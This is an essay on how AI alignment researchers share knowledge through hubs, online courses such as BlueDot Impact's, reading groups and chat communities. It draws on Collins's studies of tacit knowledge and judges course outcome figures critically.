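# Remote access to the AI alignment community: what online formats pass on and what they miss

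## What does being in the room give an alignment researcher, and what was built to replace it?

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. They ask, for example, how to train a model not to deceive its users, and how to check that the training worked. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety, the wider field around alignment, has the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them in technical research. The same author's estimate for the whole field in 2022 was 400. Most of these people work in a few cities and pass on much of what they know by talking to one another. For everyone else, there is a growing set of online substitutes: courses, reading groups, chat communities, recordings, mentorship by video call and virtual events.

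One researcher has described two chance conversations, one online and one in person. The online one took place in September 2020 at the LessWrong Community Weekend, a gathering for readers of the forum LessWrong that was held online that year. There the researcher happened to chat with Linda Linsefors, who ran AI safety events. The researcher had read about alignment for almost a decade without speaking to anyone who worked on it, and had assumed that the field needed only exceptional theorists. Linsefors made it sound short of people and open to ordinary physicists using ordinary scientific methods. A little over a year later, the researcher tried AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams take on a research project.

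The other conversation took place in Berkeley, in the kitchen of MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. On the researcher's first morning there, someone asked whether they had heard of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. They had not, so the stranger explained it on a whiteboard. It fitted what the researcher already suspected about why networks cope with data they have never seen, and they followed the subject from then on. Singular learning theory had been in print for years, but nobody had told the researcher that it existed and mattered.

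The researcher picked these cases to answer a forum user who had asked for examples of valuable chance conversations and whose own had been consistently worthless.

### Where the rooms are

Many alignment researchers live and work near one another in hubs, mainly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* adds Oxford and Washington, and notes that many jobs in the field require, or at least favour, moving to a hub. Such a move is hard for anyone with a settled life elsewhere.

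Safety organisations cluster even within single buildings. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is a physicist's account of two weeks in Berkeley with the center (ARC), which takes an unusually theoretical approach to alignment. ARC rents space in Constellation, a shared office that houses fifteen to twenty safety organisations and serves three meals a day. The physicist deliberately sat at a different table for each meal.

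People also change jobs within a hub without changing their friends. *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, argues for keeping the Berkeley hub when the pandemic had loosened everyone's ties to it. It cites the exchange of ideas, chance encounters and the ease of moving between employers (the author and a colleague had each worked at four organisations). The essay concerns the rationalist community, the social movement from which much of the alignment field grew, so it describes the social setting more than the research. Its testimony carries some weight because the author recommended staying despite disliking life in the Bay Area.

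### Why so much stays unwritten

Company policy keeps some research unpublished. From around 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned research into products, they tightened control over what staff could publish, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much research this holds back. In online discussions of OpenAI, one view is that most of its safety work is never published, and another is that most of the work relevant to extreme risks is published.

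Outside the companies, the main obstacle to publishing is time. Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, described to Transformer the attitude of someone who expects human-level AI within two years and sees no point in standing around writing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for skipping academic venues: they were too busy, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last reason should worry outsiders most, because researchers who already work with their whole audience gain little by writing for anyone else.

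Many of the researchers who skip journals still post their findings within days or weeks on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. But some people in the field hold back on principle. They argue that almost any insight into AI might speed up dangerous systems, so researchers should share such ideas privately with colleagues they trust.

### Tacit and unpublished knowledge

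All of this concerns unpublished knowledge, meaning things that someone has written down or could write down but that are not public, such as drafts, failed experiments and plans. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully put into words. The ability to ride a bicycle is an example, and it can't be passed on by email the way a draft can.

The classic evidence that scientists depend on tacit knowledge comes from laser building. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed the spread of a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. By the summer of 1971 Collins had located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and later at five laboratories in North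 America. Nobody he met had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, some with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who knew all the particulars but had never built the laser.

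Part of the trouble was that the experts did not know exactly what made their own lasers work. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the machining impossible. A third filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. Collins also found that some scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always contains enough to prove the result but never enough for a rival to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who did not know what to ask.

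The study does not quite show that people must meet in person, though it is often read that way. Telephone calls were part of the contact that worked, but they usually backed up visits, and Collins does not report how a laboratory would have fared on calls alone. He also acknowledges that lasers are a favourable case for his argument, because so much of the skill lies in visible hardware. Much alignment research is software, which one person can copy exactly from another. That makes the work easier to pass on remotely, but someone who copies a program does not learn why its author wrote it that way or what the author tried before.

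### Five kinds of knowledge, and trust

What a newcomer picks up in a hub falls roughly into five kinds, and they differ a great deal in how well they travel.

A map of the field is knowledge of who works on what, which ideas people have tried and what is in dispute. The physicist who visited ARC had followed alignment until 2022 and then drifted away, and was surprised to learn that twenty safety organisations existed, and that nearly that many shared one office. The physicist also learned that ARC had changed its agenda. It now worked from the idea that researchers should be able to understand a model through its inner mechanism at least as well as they can by running it on many inputs. Testing can show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million cases, but not that the rate is low enough for billions of users over many years. ARC's Eric Neyman had already explained the idea in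 a public blog post. Maps are the easiest kind of knowledge to write down. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), for example, lists the main laboratories with their safety teams and papers, but it is hard to know which part of a long list to read.

Technical craft is skill in doing the work, such as knowing how to set up an experiment or what to suspect first when a training run produces a strange curve. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) gives a clear example from physics. A Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time after being struck, and for about twenty years no Western laboratory could reproduce the measurement. The crystal hangs from a thread that needs a trace of grease. Too much makes the crystal wobble, too little makes the thread stick, and no one can describe the right amount in words. A team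 at Glasgow University learned it by watching a visitor from Moscow grease the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

Research taste is judgement about which questions, methods and first steps are worth pursuing, and when to stop. The same visitor showed it in knowing which steps needed care. The Glasgow team would have accepted a figure after a morning of consistent runs, but he kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed one. Yet he spent only half as long as they did pumping air out of the apparatus, because exploratory runs did not need such a good vacuum. In alignment, taste shows in the choice of problem. ARC's researchers gave their visitor small projects that served the organisation's agenda and also suited someone trained in statistical physics, which takes a good sense of both.

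Unpublished results and plans, such as drafts, failed experiments and a team's next steps, can be shared perfectly well online once somebody decides to send them. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, quotes a doctoral student who learned about unpublished research relevant to their own project at one of its online discussion days.

Knowledge of people and openings covers who is approachable, who is hiring and who might vouch for whom. The physicist reached ARC through Mike Winer, a researcher affiliated with it. They talked at a workshop in New York and found that they had acquaintances in common, and when Winer later came to give a talk, the physicist took him to dinner. The invitation to ARC came at the end of the evening, and it mattered more than an invitation for an ordinary visit would, because ARC usually hires people after a ten-week stay as a visiting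 researcher.

Anyone can read a map, but people generally share unpublished results and word of openings only with those they trust. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew than with "a random person from the internet". Among laser builders, nearly all the useful links that Collins traced also rested on some earlier exchange or acquaintance. In one case, a scientist at the laboratory seeking help had been best man to someone at the laboratory that gave it. The one link that began with a letter to strangers was shaky at first and became firmer after students went on placements at the laboratory that supplied the knowledge.

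Trust also affects how long people persist. The Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and the Moscow visitor then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither week produced the high reading, but the Glasgow scientists came away convinced because they had seen how carefully the man worked. They kept trying through months of failure until they got the reading during another week together in June 1999. In their book *The Face-to-Face Principle* (2022), Collins, Evans and colleagues hold that remote communication is enormously useful but, special circumstances aside, only after people have built trust in person. They admit that exceptions are easy to find and that their case about long-term harm is theoretical. Their claim is about what a whole society needs to function, so it does not settle whether one newcomer can earn one researcher's confidence remotely.

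### What people built

Reading groups came first. A few people read the same paper and meet on a call to discuss it, usually weekly. Some groups did this before the pandemic made it normal.

Online events followed in 2020. In August 2019, Linsefors had run a four-day unconference, an event whose attendees set the programme, at a hotel in Blackpool, England. The pandemic ruled out a repeat, so she moved it online. Linsefors's *Web-TAISU* (2020), the event's announcement and handbook, sets out an opening evening on 13 May and four days of sessions, with about four hours on a full day. She kept the days short because calls are tiring and she wanted the sessions to fall in the daytime in both Europe and the Americas, and she apologised to people in other regions. Each participant could pitch a session to the whole group, and those interested waved at the camera. She particularly encouraged people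 to bring ideas too unformed for a blog post. Attendance was free, with a suggested payment of about £100 for people in well-paid jobs.

More events came quickly. AI Safety Support lists single discussion days in June, July and August 2020, a regular series from September 2020 to March 2021, and a six-day online unconference in April 2021. The organisers tried one platform after another, including Zoom for calls and Discord, a chat service where a community can keep talking after an event ends. Web-TAISU had a channel on Slack, a similar service.

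AI Safety Camp, which first brought its teams together in person, also moved online during the pandemic. From 2021 organisers offered cohort courses, in which a small, fixed group works through the same readings and meets regularly with a facilitator who leads the discussion and answers questions about the field. Remote mentorship programmes, in which an experienced researcher supervises a newcomer's project by video call, followed in 2022 and 2023. By then far more people wanted training than the hubs had places for. Applications to MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reported in late 2025 that a place there was nearly as hard to get as one at Harvard.

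## What do online AI safety courses teach, and what do they leave out?

An online course doesn't need office space in Berkeley, so it can take many more people than a programme like MATS. The main provider is BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety and biosecurity. It traces its history to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since it took its current name in 2022.

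Most BlueDot students start with AGI Strategy, a course on where AI is heading, who controls its development and what could go wrong. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Those with a technical background can then take Technical AI Safety, or go straight to it, though BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first.

### From application form to grant

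In April 2026 BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of the applications to its AGI Strategy course and about three quarters of those to its course on governing the most capable AI models. Its staff had turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with modest job titles who were already applying for roles, going to events or building things. The staff want a plan more specific than "apply for fellowships", a line they see in dozens of applications every round. They also use the application form to guess how someone will behave in a live discussion.

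The readings for AGI Strategy are free online, and BlueDot says openly that people apply for its community, grants and one-to-one advice. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a course that is also free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then meet on Zoom for two hours in a group of about eight with a facilitator. BlueDot runs groups across many time zones and matches people by availability.

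Participants should already know roughly how developers train a language model. The course introduces the main lines of technical work. One is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model computes its answers, and evaluations test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Researchers in AI control look for ways to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

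Graduates can apply for a Project Sprint, in which they do a small piece of research with help from an expert. The January 2026 sprint lasted five weeks. One participant, Ivan Wiryadi, worked with published probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in this case to flag high-stakes conversations. Wiryadi translated the test data into Indonesian and ran the probes without retraining them. On the model Llama 3.1 8B, their average score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores fell far more, by between 6 and 13%, when the probes moved from synthetic training data to realistic test data, and Wiryadi judged that gap the more pressing concern for anyone who wants to use them. BlueDot named the project an outstanding submission, so most of the others were presumably weaker. Still, it is real research, with a clear question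 and a result that others can check.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* invites accepted participants to apply for a Rapid Grant to cover the computing time their projects need. The application form takes most people less than fifteen minutes, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. By April 2026 BlueDot had made 77 Rapid Grants worth a little over $50,000 in total, or about $650 each. The best projects go on to an online showcase, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*, where presenters speak for two or three minutes each and then take questions in small groups.

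BlueDot staff also look for promising participants during courses and introduce them to hiring managers and the people who run fellowships. Participants join a Slack community where members share job leads. BlueDot's larger grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, are less tied to the courses, since people who have never taken a course can apply.

### What the facilitator does

BlueDot promises that an AI safety expert will lead every discussion, answer technical questions and connect the reading to current work in laboratories. Its course page does not define "expert". Much of the job is running a good meeting. Chris Strahle, a doctor by training who leads biosecurity groups, explained how to do this in a guide that BlueDot Impact published in August 2026.

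Two days before a session, Strahle reminds the group to prepare and asks who is taking which exercise, so that they don't all bring the same one. Strahle also writes out answers to the exercises beforehand, which makes it easier to challenge people constructively. Participants keep their cameras on and raise a virtual hand to speak. When someone has talked for a minute or two, Strahle raises a hand to signal that they should wrap up, and if that fails, interrupts, summarises the point and moves on. Anyone who has not prepared has to reschedule. Strahle used to let them sit in silently, but they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared the next time.

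Facilitators also speak for the field, so it matters what they know. In summer 2021 the course was still a project of EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The group roughly classified 24 of its 28 facilitators as having either an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science or some skill in machine learning but no doctorate. The 15 who returned a feedback form had read, on average, about two thirds of the core readings before the course began.

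In 2022 the organisers ran so short of facilitators that they sent last-minute messages to people they knew. They later began hiring teaching fellows, who work half time or more, lead five to ten groups each, and must run a mock discussion to get the job. This has probably improved the discussions. But someone who leads that many groups has limited time for research, and is more likely to know what is in the literature than what a laboratory tried last month. Go-betweens without first-hand experience failed in Collins's laser study, but facilitators of an introductory course have an easier job, because they mostly teach material that is already written down.

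### The 2021 round

The course grew out of dissatisfaction with a reading group. In November 2020 an organiser at EA Cambridge talked to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, about the local AI safety group, whose members read a paper and then met to discuss it. Keen newcomers lacked the background and stopped coming, while people who knew the subject learned little. Even the regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that covered the field in order, and he and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, tried it out on ten leaders of local AI safety groups in early 2021.

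The organiser expected about 50 applications for the summer round and received about 260, possibly because much of the world was in lockdown. EA Cambridge accepted 168 people. After an introduction to machine learning, they met in groups of about five for an hour and a half each week for seven weeks, with about two hours of reading a week. They could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on their own project.

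About 120 of them, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. That is high for a voluntary, ungraded online course, although groups varied widely, with some thriving and a few dwindling to nothing.

Only 83 participants, just under half of those accepted, filled in the feedback form, and people who enjoyed a course are more likely to fill in its form. Respondents rated their facilitators 8.4 out of 10, the discussions 7.8 and the readings 7.5. Many valued the weekly meeting because it made them do the reading. One participant would otherwise have spent another year or two reading the occasional paper, with less idea of which ones to choose. Others valued the overview of the field they got from the readings. Some had never been in a group that took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and found it helpful to meet likeable, sensible people who did.

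Participants rated the written exercises lowest, at 5.7 out of 10. Facilitators rarely brought them up in the discussions, so participants saw little reason to do them. BlueDot now builds its sessions around exercises that people prepare beforehand. The projects scored 6.6, and their ratings varied more than those of any other part. Most of the low marks came from people who had never finished a project. But many participants wanted more time, a collaborator or more help from someone experienced. One said it would have helped immensely to spend fifteen minutes discussing a project idea with someone who could judge its scope and point out likely problems.

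Participants also wanted to meet more people than the course allowed. The organisers held only two social events, each with about ten people, and the free version of their Slack pairing tool could match only 24 of the roughly 200 people on the programme. When the organisers asked what support would help participants' careers, the suggestions included introductions to experts or mentors.

At the end of the course, participants put their chance of working in AI safety at 68% on average, up from 57.5% before it. The earlier figure is a weak baseline because participants gave it in retrospect, on the same form. The organisers waited until the end to ask for both because applicants might exaggerate their commitment to get in. But people who have just enjoyed a course may also underrate how committed they were before it. The organisers had to check later to learn whether anyone's career had changed.

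### Where the 2022 students went

In 2022 the organisers of the alignment course received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of £440 per student. From the application forms and CVs, they estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later they sent out a survey and searched for every student on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and counted 123 people working on AI safety more or less full time. They published that as 37% of the cohort, though 123 out of 342 is nearer 36%.

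That left 105 more people in the field than at the start. Of these, 85 had already written on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had expressed no such interest and had planned a different career or none at all. After comparing the old plans with the survey answers, the organisers judged that most of these 20 would not have been in AI safety without the course, but their conclusion gives the estimate as all 20.

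The whole cohort cost 342 times £440, or £150,480. The cost per person depends heavily on whom one counts.

| Who counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on AI safety two years later | 123 | about £1,220 |
| The increase since the start of the course | 105 | about £1,430 |
| Those judged unlikely to be there otherwise | 20 | about £7,520 |

The 37% figure measures where the students ended up. It would be useful to an employer deciding whether to recruit from the course, who doesn't need to know why the students are good. A donor needs to know the course's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Only the 20, about 6% of the cohort, come close to showing that. Most of the others in the 37% were already on their way. Their outcomes may reflect a selection effect, meaning good results that come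 from whom a programme admits and not from what it does. The field was also growing quickly, so someone who wanted a job in AI safety in 2022 would have found more openings by 2024 with or without a course.

The figure of 20 may be too high, because people with no plans to work in AI safety were still interested enough to apply for a course on it, and some would have found another way in. The judges had also run the course. Or the figure may be too low, because some of the 85 with tentative plans might have given up on them. Several said in the survey that the course had helped them find a good role sooner, which the figure doesn't count. Even if the true number were only five, each new full-time researcher would have cost about £30,000, which is not a lot. These sums exclude the students' own time.

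The organisers could easily have improved on this by searching online, in the same way, for the 108 applicants they turned down in 2022. Rejected applicants were probably weaker on average, so the comparison would have made the course look more effective than it was. But if a quarter of them had also been working in AI safety by 2024, the 37% would be much weaker evidence of the course's effect.

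### The current figure

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". Alongside the claim, it does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure covers, when they graduated, or how many already had such a role or were about to get one. It is also unclear whether someone who takes two courses counts once or twice.

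The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, more than twice the 2025 estimate of 1,100 full-time workers in the whole field. On its course pages, BlueDot claims only that "100s" of the people it has trained are now working on making AI go well. Both claims could be true if the 25% describes one recent group, if many people start a course without graduating, or if the roles include biosecurity or government work that would not be counted as AI safety jobs.

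BlueDot is also much more selective now. In 2022 it accepted about three quarters of applicants, but in 2026 it was rejecting more than half from its introductory course and looking for people who were already taking action. Such people are likely to find good roles within six months whatever course they take. Selection therefore probably explains more of the 25% than it did of the 2022 result, and BlueDot has not published an estimate like the 20 alongside it. This weakness is common. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of such programmes, found the strongest claims in the weakest documents, such as recruitment posts.

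### Four or five days in a room

BlueDot Impact has also begun bringing people together in person. In autumn 2025 it hosted seven participants in its office for five days. They had signed up for an in-person version of its AGI Strategy course, but on the first day the staff decided to run something closer to an incubator for new organisations, which disoriented them. The staff aimed to find at least one pair of co-founders, but they could see that same day that no two of the seven would start anything together, and they blamed themselves for not selecting for it. The week did produce six documents, each setting out a problem and a possible solution, on subjects such as data-centre security. One participant had a first idea on Tuesday and a compelling pitch by Friday.

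BlueDot concluded that meeting in person helps people exchange ideas, develop plans and collaborate in unexpected ways. That may well be true, but the in-person week is poor evidence for it, because no online group did the same work for comparison and the collaboration that the staff most wanted did not happen.

BlueDot Impact also used its online course, AGI Strategy, to select participants for these weeks. The course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million, and BlueDot invited a handful of them to come in person. Incubator Week now takes place in San Francisco, where BlueDot moved its headquarters in 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists up to $200,000 in funding for participants.

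Another experiment dealt with context, the background that insiders take for granted in conversation. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes four days at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, from 31 August to 3 September 2026. The 24 participants included newcomers and people already working in the field. They read primary sources on AI's capabilities and risks, discussed them in small groups, and debated from positions the organisers assigned. They also compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI and talked about safety organisations. Each participant drafted a memo on their career options and next steps, got feedback on their plans, and had one-to-one conversations with facilitators, practitioners and other participants.

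The week aimed to help people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute, according to BlueDot Impact's introduction to "Can you teach context?", an article about the week by Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman. The article came out on 10 September, a week after the event, too early to know whether anyone's career had changed. BlueDot's page on the week lists the activities but no results.

Much of the programme would have fitted an online course, since people can read, discuss and debate on Zoom. It went beyond a standard unit of Technical AI Safety by including one-to-one conversations with practitioners and mixing newcomers with insiders. Participants also had four days with little else to do. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which of these features mattered, or whether participants needed to be in Berkeley for any part of the programme.

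One person who has facilitated for BlueDot thinks the setting matters. The facilitator was discussing experienced candidates who kept failing to get safety jobs, most of whom had taken several BlueDot courses, and suspected that many were a poor cultural fit. The facilitator considered this hard to address online and expected Context Week to be a better format for it, but was guessing at what employers want and gave no results from the week. BlueDot now advertises an eight-week, full-time fellowship in San Francisco for early 2027, promising "years of AI safety context".

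### Which kinds of knowledge the courses carried

The courses are best at giving students an overview of the field. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* is a software engineer's account of taking one. The engineer had done some reading beforehand but had never engaged with whole threads of research, and the course supplied "at least a working map" of them. The unit on mechanistic interpretability also led to a new project. The engineer gave much of the credit to the discussions, which brought out disagreements in the field and made the reading easier to remember.

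People can learn some of this without a group. One person who worked through an earlier version of the curriculum alone learned the vocabulary and the main threat scenarios, and became better at noticing when prominent people disagreed. That reader regretted the lack of accountability and of counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. Any curriculum written by insiders may leave out such counter-arguments. One participant in the 2021 round came away thinking that the AI safety community was too insular.

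The courses teach little technical skill. Reading about interpretability does not teach participants what to suspect when an experiment goes wrong, and thirty hours leave little time for practice. The Project Sprint teaches more, because participants have to write code, run a model and explain the result. Its five weeks are enough to learn how to do one small study. The sprint also provides the expert help that participants in 2021 lacked.

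Online courses barely teach research taste. Members of a discussion group can talk about why an approach seems promising, but they do not watch an experienced researcher choose between projects or abandon one. The participant who wanted fifteen minutes of feedback on a project idea was asking for this kind of judgement.

The courses leave out unpublished results and plans largely because the curriculum uses publicly available material. A facilitator who is not doing research also has few drafts or failed experiments to share. Some unpublished work may circulate in the Slack community or in conversation after a session, but participants' accounts of the courses do not mention it.

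Online courses give participants uneven access to people and job openings. Everyone meets about eight peers and a facilitator and can read job leads on Slack, but introductions to hiring managers depend on BlueDot's staff noticing someone. A facilitator who has watched a person argue for twelve hours has some basis for a recommendation, and even in 2021 facilitators were willing to guess how many of their group would end up in the field. But the trust is between the participant and BlueDot, so a researcher with an opening still has to rely on BlueDot's judgment. BlueDot also sometimes pays for people to travel and make contacts in person. One of its Rapid Grants gave Aaron Maiwald $5,000 to attend a biosecurity conference in Washington, travel to San Francisco and meet senior people in the field, and BlueDot counts the grant among its highest-impact bets.

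## What reaches people through reading groups, Slack and Discord?

Most reading groups and chat servers accept anyone, including people BlueDot has turned down. They are cheap to run and require little commitment. But an organiser who admits everyone cannot assume that members know the same things, and this causes many of these groups' problems.

### Why mixed groups fall apart

In an open reading group, an organiser picks a paper and a time, and whoever turns up discusses it. The Cambridge group that preceded BlueDot's first course worked this way. It was the only regular AI safety activity in the city, so people came regardless of their background. It was unclear whether they needed to know machine learning.

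The group lost its newcomers and taught its experts little because research papers assume a lot of earlier work. Members either explain that work, which the experts already know, or skip it and lose the newcomers. More sessions don't necessarily help, because the next paper may depend on different earlier work. Someone who attends for a year can read fifty papers without learning how they fit together, which probably explains the random gaps in what the Cambridge regulars knew. How much an expert learned in an evening also depended on who else came.

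Reading groups work better with some structure. *Why are reading groups and journal clubs bad so often?* recommends giving each member a job, such as summarising the paper, explaining its vocabulary or connecting it to other work. Members then take turns speaking, which prevents awkward silences and boring tangents. This only works if the organiser knows in advance who is coming and no more than about six people attend. For larger or less predictable groups, the essay recommends having one person present the paper and lead the discussion.

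### Groups with a steady host or a narrow subject

The AISafety.com Reading Group has run since at least early 2017. In an early announcement, *AI Safety Reading Group*, the host promised to publish slides before each meeting and present the article, so that people could join without having read it. Meetings start with small talk and introductions. The host then summarises the paper for 20 to 30 minutes, everyone discusses it, and they choose the next one. The summaries go on YouTube, according to the group's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AISafety.com Reading Group*. The group had reached session 327 by 2025, and by March 2026 it was meeting fortnightly instead of weekly.

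A good summary lets newcomers follow the discussion, but experts probably gained more from the guests. A later announcement, also called *AI Safety Reading Group*, lists Paul Christiano, who went on to found ARC, along with Rohin Shah, Eric Drexler, Scott Garrabrant and several other well-known researchers. Stuart Armstrong presented a research agenda. The weekly call was free, and anyone with Skype could ask these researchers questions. The host has also used the group to work through disagreements. For session 328, the host and a participant named Petr prepared a joint presentation on a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. They had put a lot of effort into understanding each other and still disagreed. The announcements give no attendance figures, so it is hard to say how many people benefited.

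A weekly group on evaluations has a narrower subject. BlueDot gave Justin Dollman $3,000 to lead it, and Andreas Turanski has since taken over as host. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Evals*, someone presents a paper for up to 20 minutes and the group then discusses it for 40. The group's log, *AI Safety Evals Reading Group*, lists 61 sessions between April 2025 and early August 2026, 15 of them presented by an author of the paper. The group was still running in the autumn, when an author was due to present a paper less than six weeks after its release. Authors can tell the group what they tried but left out of the paper.

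The narrow subject also lets one session build on another. In February 2026 the group spent two weeks on sets of tasks for measuring how well AI agents do long pieces of work, then heard from Nathan Witkin, a critic of a well-known graph based partly on those tasks. In April, Morgan Sinclaire presented the paper that started research on AI control and, a week later, a paper of their own on when to trust one AI model to monitor another. A newcomer who attended the first of these sessions would have had the background for the second.

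In April 2026 BlueDot Impact wanted to raise weekly attendance from about 120 people to 300. Those figures appear to include newer groups on AI governance and on AI and cybersecurity, so the evaluations group alone is probably smaller. Other groups publish even less about attendance. AI-Plans' *Weekly AI Alignment Paper Reading Groups* shows 52 sign-ups for a ten-week series on Discord, but many people who sign up for free online events never come. The *AI Safety Philosophy Reading Group* takes applications, assigns up to three hours of preparation and places six or seven people with a facilitator. This solves the problem of mixed backgrounds, but it means the group isn't open to everyone and closely resembles a cohort course.

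### Who is in the chat communities

Chat communities are open all the time, unlike reading groups, which meet for an hour or so. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory that also covers online groups, describes the AI Alignment Slack as the biggest real-time community for people interested in AI safety. AISafety.com's home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, puts its membership in the thousands. The Slack has channels for general discussion, particular research fields, local groups, introductions and finding someone to study with. Organisers of online events sometimes send participants there instead of setting up a new workspace. At least one individual donor has joined it, along with other servers, to look for alignment projects to fund, so a newcomer who posts there may reach potential funders as well as other newcomers.

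EleutherAI is more like a laboratory that anyone can join. According to EleutherAI's history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that a member with a research question runs a first experiment, recruits volunteers, asks for computing time and may get a channel for the project. Almost every channel is public, so others can read along and offer help. EleutherAI's own researchers discuss their work there, and one section is for alignment, with reading groups for beginners. They report that people with little computer science and no research experience have led projects within weeks, but they don't say how many.

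By 2023 EleutherAI's server had more than 22,000 members, but it was not a place for beginners' questions. This was one reason to start a separate server for mechanistic interpretability. The founder wrote in *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* that 46 people had made one interpretability project their first choice at AI Safety Camp, far more than a small team could take. The new server would let the rest organise their own projects. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, replied to the announcement with a list of 200 open problems.

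Three years later the server had over 3,000 members, most of them silent. Its two organisers asked for funding to revive it with hackathons, research projects and a newsletter, at a cost of $100,000 or more for a year of full-time work. In their Manifund appeal, *Mechanistic interpretability discord events and research*, they admit that the server has never been very active for its size. They say the plan could fail if people still don't want to use the server, or if it attracts people who don't produce good research. According to the server's website, the weekly reading group has led to fruitful partnerships. Both could be true, since a server can be useful to a small group even if most members ignore it.

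Alignment Ecosystem Development labels this server "very active", but it gives that label to a large share of the communities it lists, so the label is not much of a guide. It rates the server for singular learning theory "active" and gives no member count. None of these communities appears to publish how many members post each week, how many questions get an answer, or how often a senior researcher answers. Even a count of messages would be useful, because activity can collapse while a server stays open. LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong Slack* gives such counts for a related community that is not mainly about alignment. Its members sent 1,500 to 2,500 messages a week in November 2019 and at most 200 a week in April 2024.

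### From ten slides to a conference paper

The clearest record of early results spreading through open channels is that of sparse autoencoders, which became a widely used tool in interpretability. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of these patterns by trying to rebuild the model's activity from as few entries at a time as possible.

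Around the end of 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, posted an interim report on the method. The autoencoder recovered the known patterns that its researchers had used to make artificial data, but it struggled on a real language model. *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of ten slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, then described further work from January and February 2023, with promising results on an extremely small model. Most research groups would have kept slides like these to themselves until they had a paper.

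Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham set out to repeat the work. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* they released code that anyone could test and extend. Lee Sharkey, one of the original researchers, answered their questions. About two weeks later they posted *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, which repeated the main results from the slides. They trained their own small language model in about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. They invited readers to follow the research, and perhaps contribute, in a thread on EleutherAI's Discord.

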